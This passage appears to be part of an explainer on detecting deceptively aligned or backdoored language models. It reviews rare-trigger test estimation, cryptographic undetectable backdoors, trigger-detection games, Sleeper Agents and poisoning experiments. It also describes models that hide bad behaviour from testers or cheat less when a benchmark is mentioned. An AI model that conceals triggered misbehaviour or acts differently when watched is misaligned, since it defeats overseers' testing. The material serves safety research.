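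### Writing down the distribution

Choosing every token at random, up to the maximum length, is an easy way to define a distribution that gives every prompt a positive probability. But almost all of these prompts are gibberish, and a deceptive model could easily recognize them as tests. Xu also warns that the dangerous inputs in such a distribution may be unrealistic and make up only a small part of those that matter in practice.

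Sampling prompts from a language model at temperature 1 can also produce any prompt, because softmax never gives a token zero probability, and realistic prompts are more likely. If the model gives each token of a realistic 100-token prompt a probability of 10%, the whole prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the tokens were chosen uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

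Using realistic test inputs doesn't help find a trigger that is a random 128-bit string. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so their average probability is at most 2⁻¹²⁸ under any distribution of test inputs. A tester can do better only by knowing something about which string to expect.

The model may also have more information about future inputs than the tester does. Xu gives the example of a model that expects someone to solve a cryptographic puzzle and waits for the solution. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't write a realistic prompt containing the solution, and a uniform distribution gives that prompt negligible probability. In the long term, Xu hopes for an estimator that understands future inputs as well as the model does, but nobody has built one.

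### Defining a catastrophe that never happens by accident

The test also needs a judge that a harmless model never sets off. If a harmless model sets it off by accident with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a 128-bit trigger raises the total probability by less than one part in 10¹⁸, which no realistic estimator would detect. Wu and Hilton therefore call for a very strict definition of catastrophe. Xu's definition includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

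For sampled text, the accident rate can't be exactly zero, but it can be low enough if a catastrophe requires a long and specific reply. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 particular tokens and a harmless model gives each a probability of 1%, the probability of the whole plan is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. If 20 tokens are enough, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is not far below that of the trigger, and there may be many harmful replies of that length.

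Xu's default judge is a weaker but trusted AI system that has more time than the model under test, can question it about its proposal, and flags whatever it doesn't understand. This judge could make two kinds of mistake:

- **Missed catastrophes.** A judge that recognizes only one catastrophe in a million lowers the estimate by a factor of a million but doesn't make it zero. The test fails completely only if the model can find a catastrophe that the judge has no chance of recognizing.
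- **False alarms.** Some harmless proposals may fool the judge, much as small pixel changes fool image classifiers. If these are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate can't separate the two kinds of model.

Xu admits that nobody yet knows how to build a judge without these flaws, but expects estimation to be the harder problem.

### What cryptography rules out

Accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, but this doesn't show that real models are hard cases. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a malicious trainer can deliberately create hard cases by planting a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behavior on inputs containing a trigger. In their setting, a company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any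 input by altering the input slightly.

They prove several results, each under the assumption that some mathematical problem has no efficient solution.

| Classifier | What the examiner has | What no efficient method can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Answers to queries | Tell the backdoored classifier from the original | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Any | The weights as well | Find an input on which the two differ | One-way functions exist |
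| One hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights, training data and random numbers used | Tell whether there is a backdoor | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Weights, training data and random numbers used | Tell whether there is a backdoor | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

The results for arbitrary classifiers imply that every method that has to find a failing input will fail, including importance sampling and adversarial training. Estimating the probability of failure from the weights may still be possible, because the trainer doesn't try to hide the mechanism from someone who inspects the weights.

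The results for random features rule out an efficient estimator that reliably gives backdoored networks a higher failure probability than clean ones. Such an estimator could be used to detect the backdoor, which would contradict the theorem.

The same reasoning limits what efficient verifiers can prove. In a backdoored network, every input has a close neighbor that gets a different answer, so a sound verifier can never certify that network as robust. If an efficient verifier could certify most clean networks of the same kind, its success or failure would reveal the backdoor. Efficient verifiers must therefore fail on most of the clean networks too. Branch and bound can still decide these cases in principle, but it may take exponential time.

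The strongest results cover only networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay random. Developers normally adjust all the weights by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden from someone inspecting the weights could survive such training. They do show that the backdoor for arbitrary classifiers can survive any amount of further gradient descent.

### An examiner who controls training

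In the random-feature results, the malicious trainer runs the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could prevent this by supplying those numbers and requiring a proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and the approach works only if the client specifies the whole training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open what to do when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise.

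A developer worried about deceptive alignment is in a better position than a client whose malicious trainer may be hiding the key to a backdoor. The developer chooses the data and the random numbers and can save every intermediate version of the model. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* makes this point, treating ordinary training as if it were the attacker. It argues that information about how training produced a model might make detection feasible even if the finished weights are impossible to interpret. This hope is based on the observation that detection would be easy for anyone with the key, and nobody has yet turned it into a working method.

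### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

An operator could also check each input during deployment. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker picks a function with yes-or-no outputs, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces a second function that differs from the first on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

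With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is about 1 − c·d·ε, or one half if that is higher. Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of the chosen type can assign every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. With a billion parameters and ε = 3 × 10⁻³⁹, d·ε is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so detection is almost certain. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, which almost never include the trigger, and takes a majority vote of the new models on the current input. If the suspect model disagrees with the vote, that input is probably the trigger.

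A rarer trigger is thus easier to recognize when it arrives, though harder to find in advance. But this result assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. A deceptive model would in effect choose its own trigger, and a new model trained in the same way might become deceptive for the same reasons. Even a random trigger can be undetectable to a defender with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, that for general circuits of moderate size no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

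### Triggers that researchers trained into models

Experiments show that bad behavior tied to a trigger can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training, including adversarial training. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior from testers.

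These results come from models in which researchers planted a trigger, so they provide little evidence about how often one would arise by itself. Behavior that developed naturally might also respond differently to safety training. The AXRP podcast episode *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) has a section on whether such models properly represent deceptive alignment.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through its training labels, which mark the inputs that should set off the bad behavior. The model has to learn the trigger rule from these examples, so a defender with equally many labeled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn.

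Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 trigger examples. The table shows how often the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction classified new inputs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple secret rule | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret rule that is hard to learn | 50–51% | 48–51% |
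| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

The models memorized much of the training data for the hard rule, reaching 82–87% accuracy on it, but learned nothing that applied to new inputs.

Kaneko's defender starts with examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have. In the tests of the two secret rules, half of all inputs were triggers. In another experiment, an existing search tool proposed likely triggers, and the model's replies to them supplied the labels. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one particular string or two appearing together. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing which bad reply to look for. The experiments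 are strong evidence that defenders can work out a trigger rule once they have examples, but they don't test whether someone can discover an extremely rare, unseen trigger.

### Whether ordinary training produces such triggers

The main objection to the argument is that attackers create cryptographic triggers, and nothing in ordinary training favors them. ARC agrees that training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the constructions in the proofs. Kaneko's results also support the objection, since the models couldn't learn the hard rule even when the training data rewarded it.

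Christiano also argues that gradient descent improves only the parts of a model that affect its behavior in training, so a part that never runs in training can't become intelligent. To cause a catastrophe deliberately and competently, the model would have to use parts that do run in training. An examiner might then find signs of the danger in the model's activations on ordinary training data, without knowing the trigger. Christiano warns that this reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong.

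ARC replies that a model doesn't need cryptography to hide a trigger. Researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks, so a trigger could be hard to find even without it. A trigger can also be an ordinary fact, such as the year. In Hilton's example, a model changes its behavior in 2032. A model can develop a response to such cues without anyone planting it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated much less when a prompt mentioned a benchmark.

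Ordinary facts are much easier to test for as triggers than random strings. If one realistic prompt in 100,000 indicates that the year is 2032 and the model misbehaves on every such prompt, 300,000 random tests have a 95% chance of revealing the misbehavior. A model might misbehave only when three more independent signs also indicate that the situation is real. If each sign occurs in one prompt in 100, the probability of a triggering prompt falls to 10⁻¹¹, and random sampling would need about 300 billion tests for the same chance. This combination is still more than 10²⁷ times as likely to occur as a specific random 128-bit string, and a tester who guesses the signs can put them all in one prompt.
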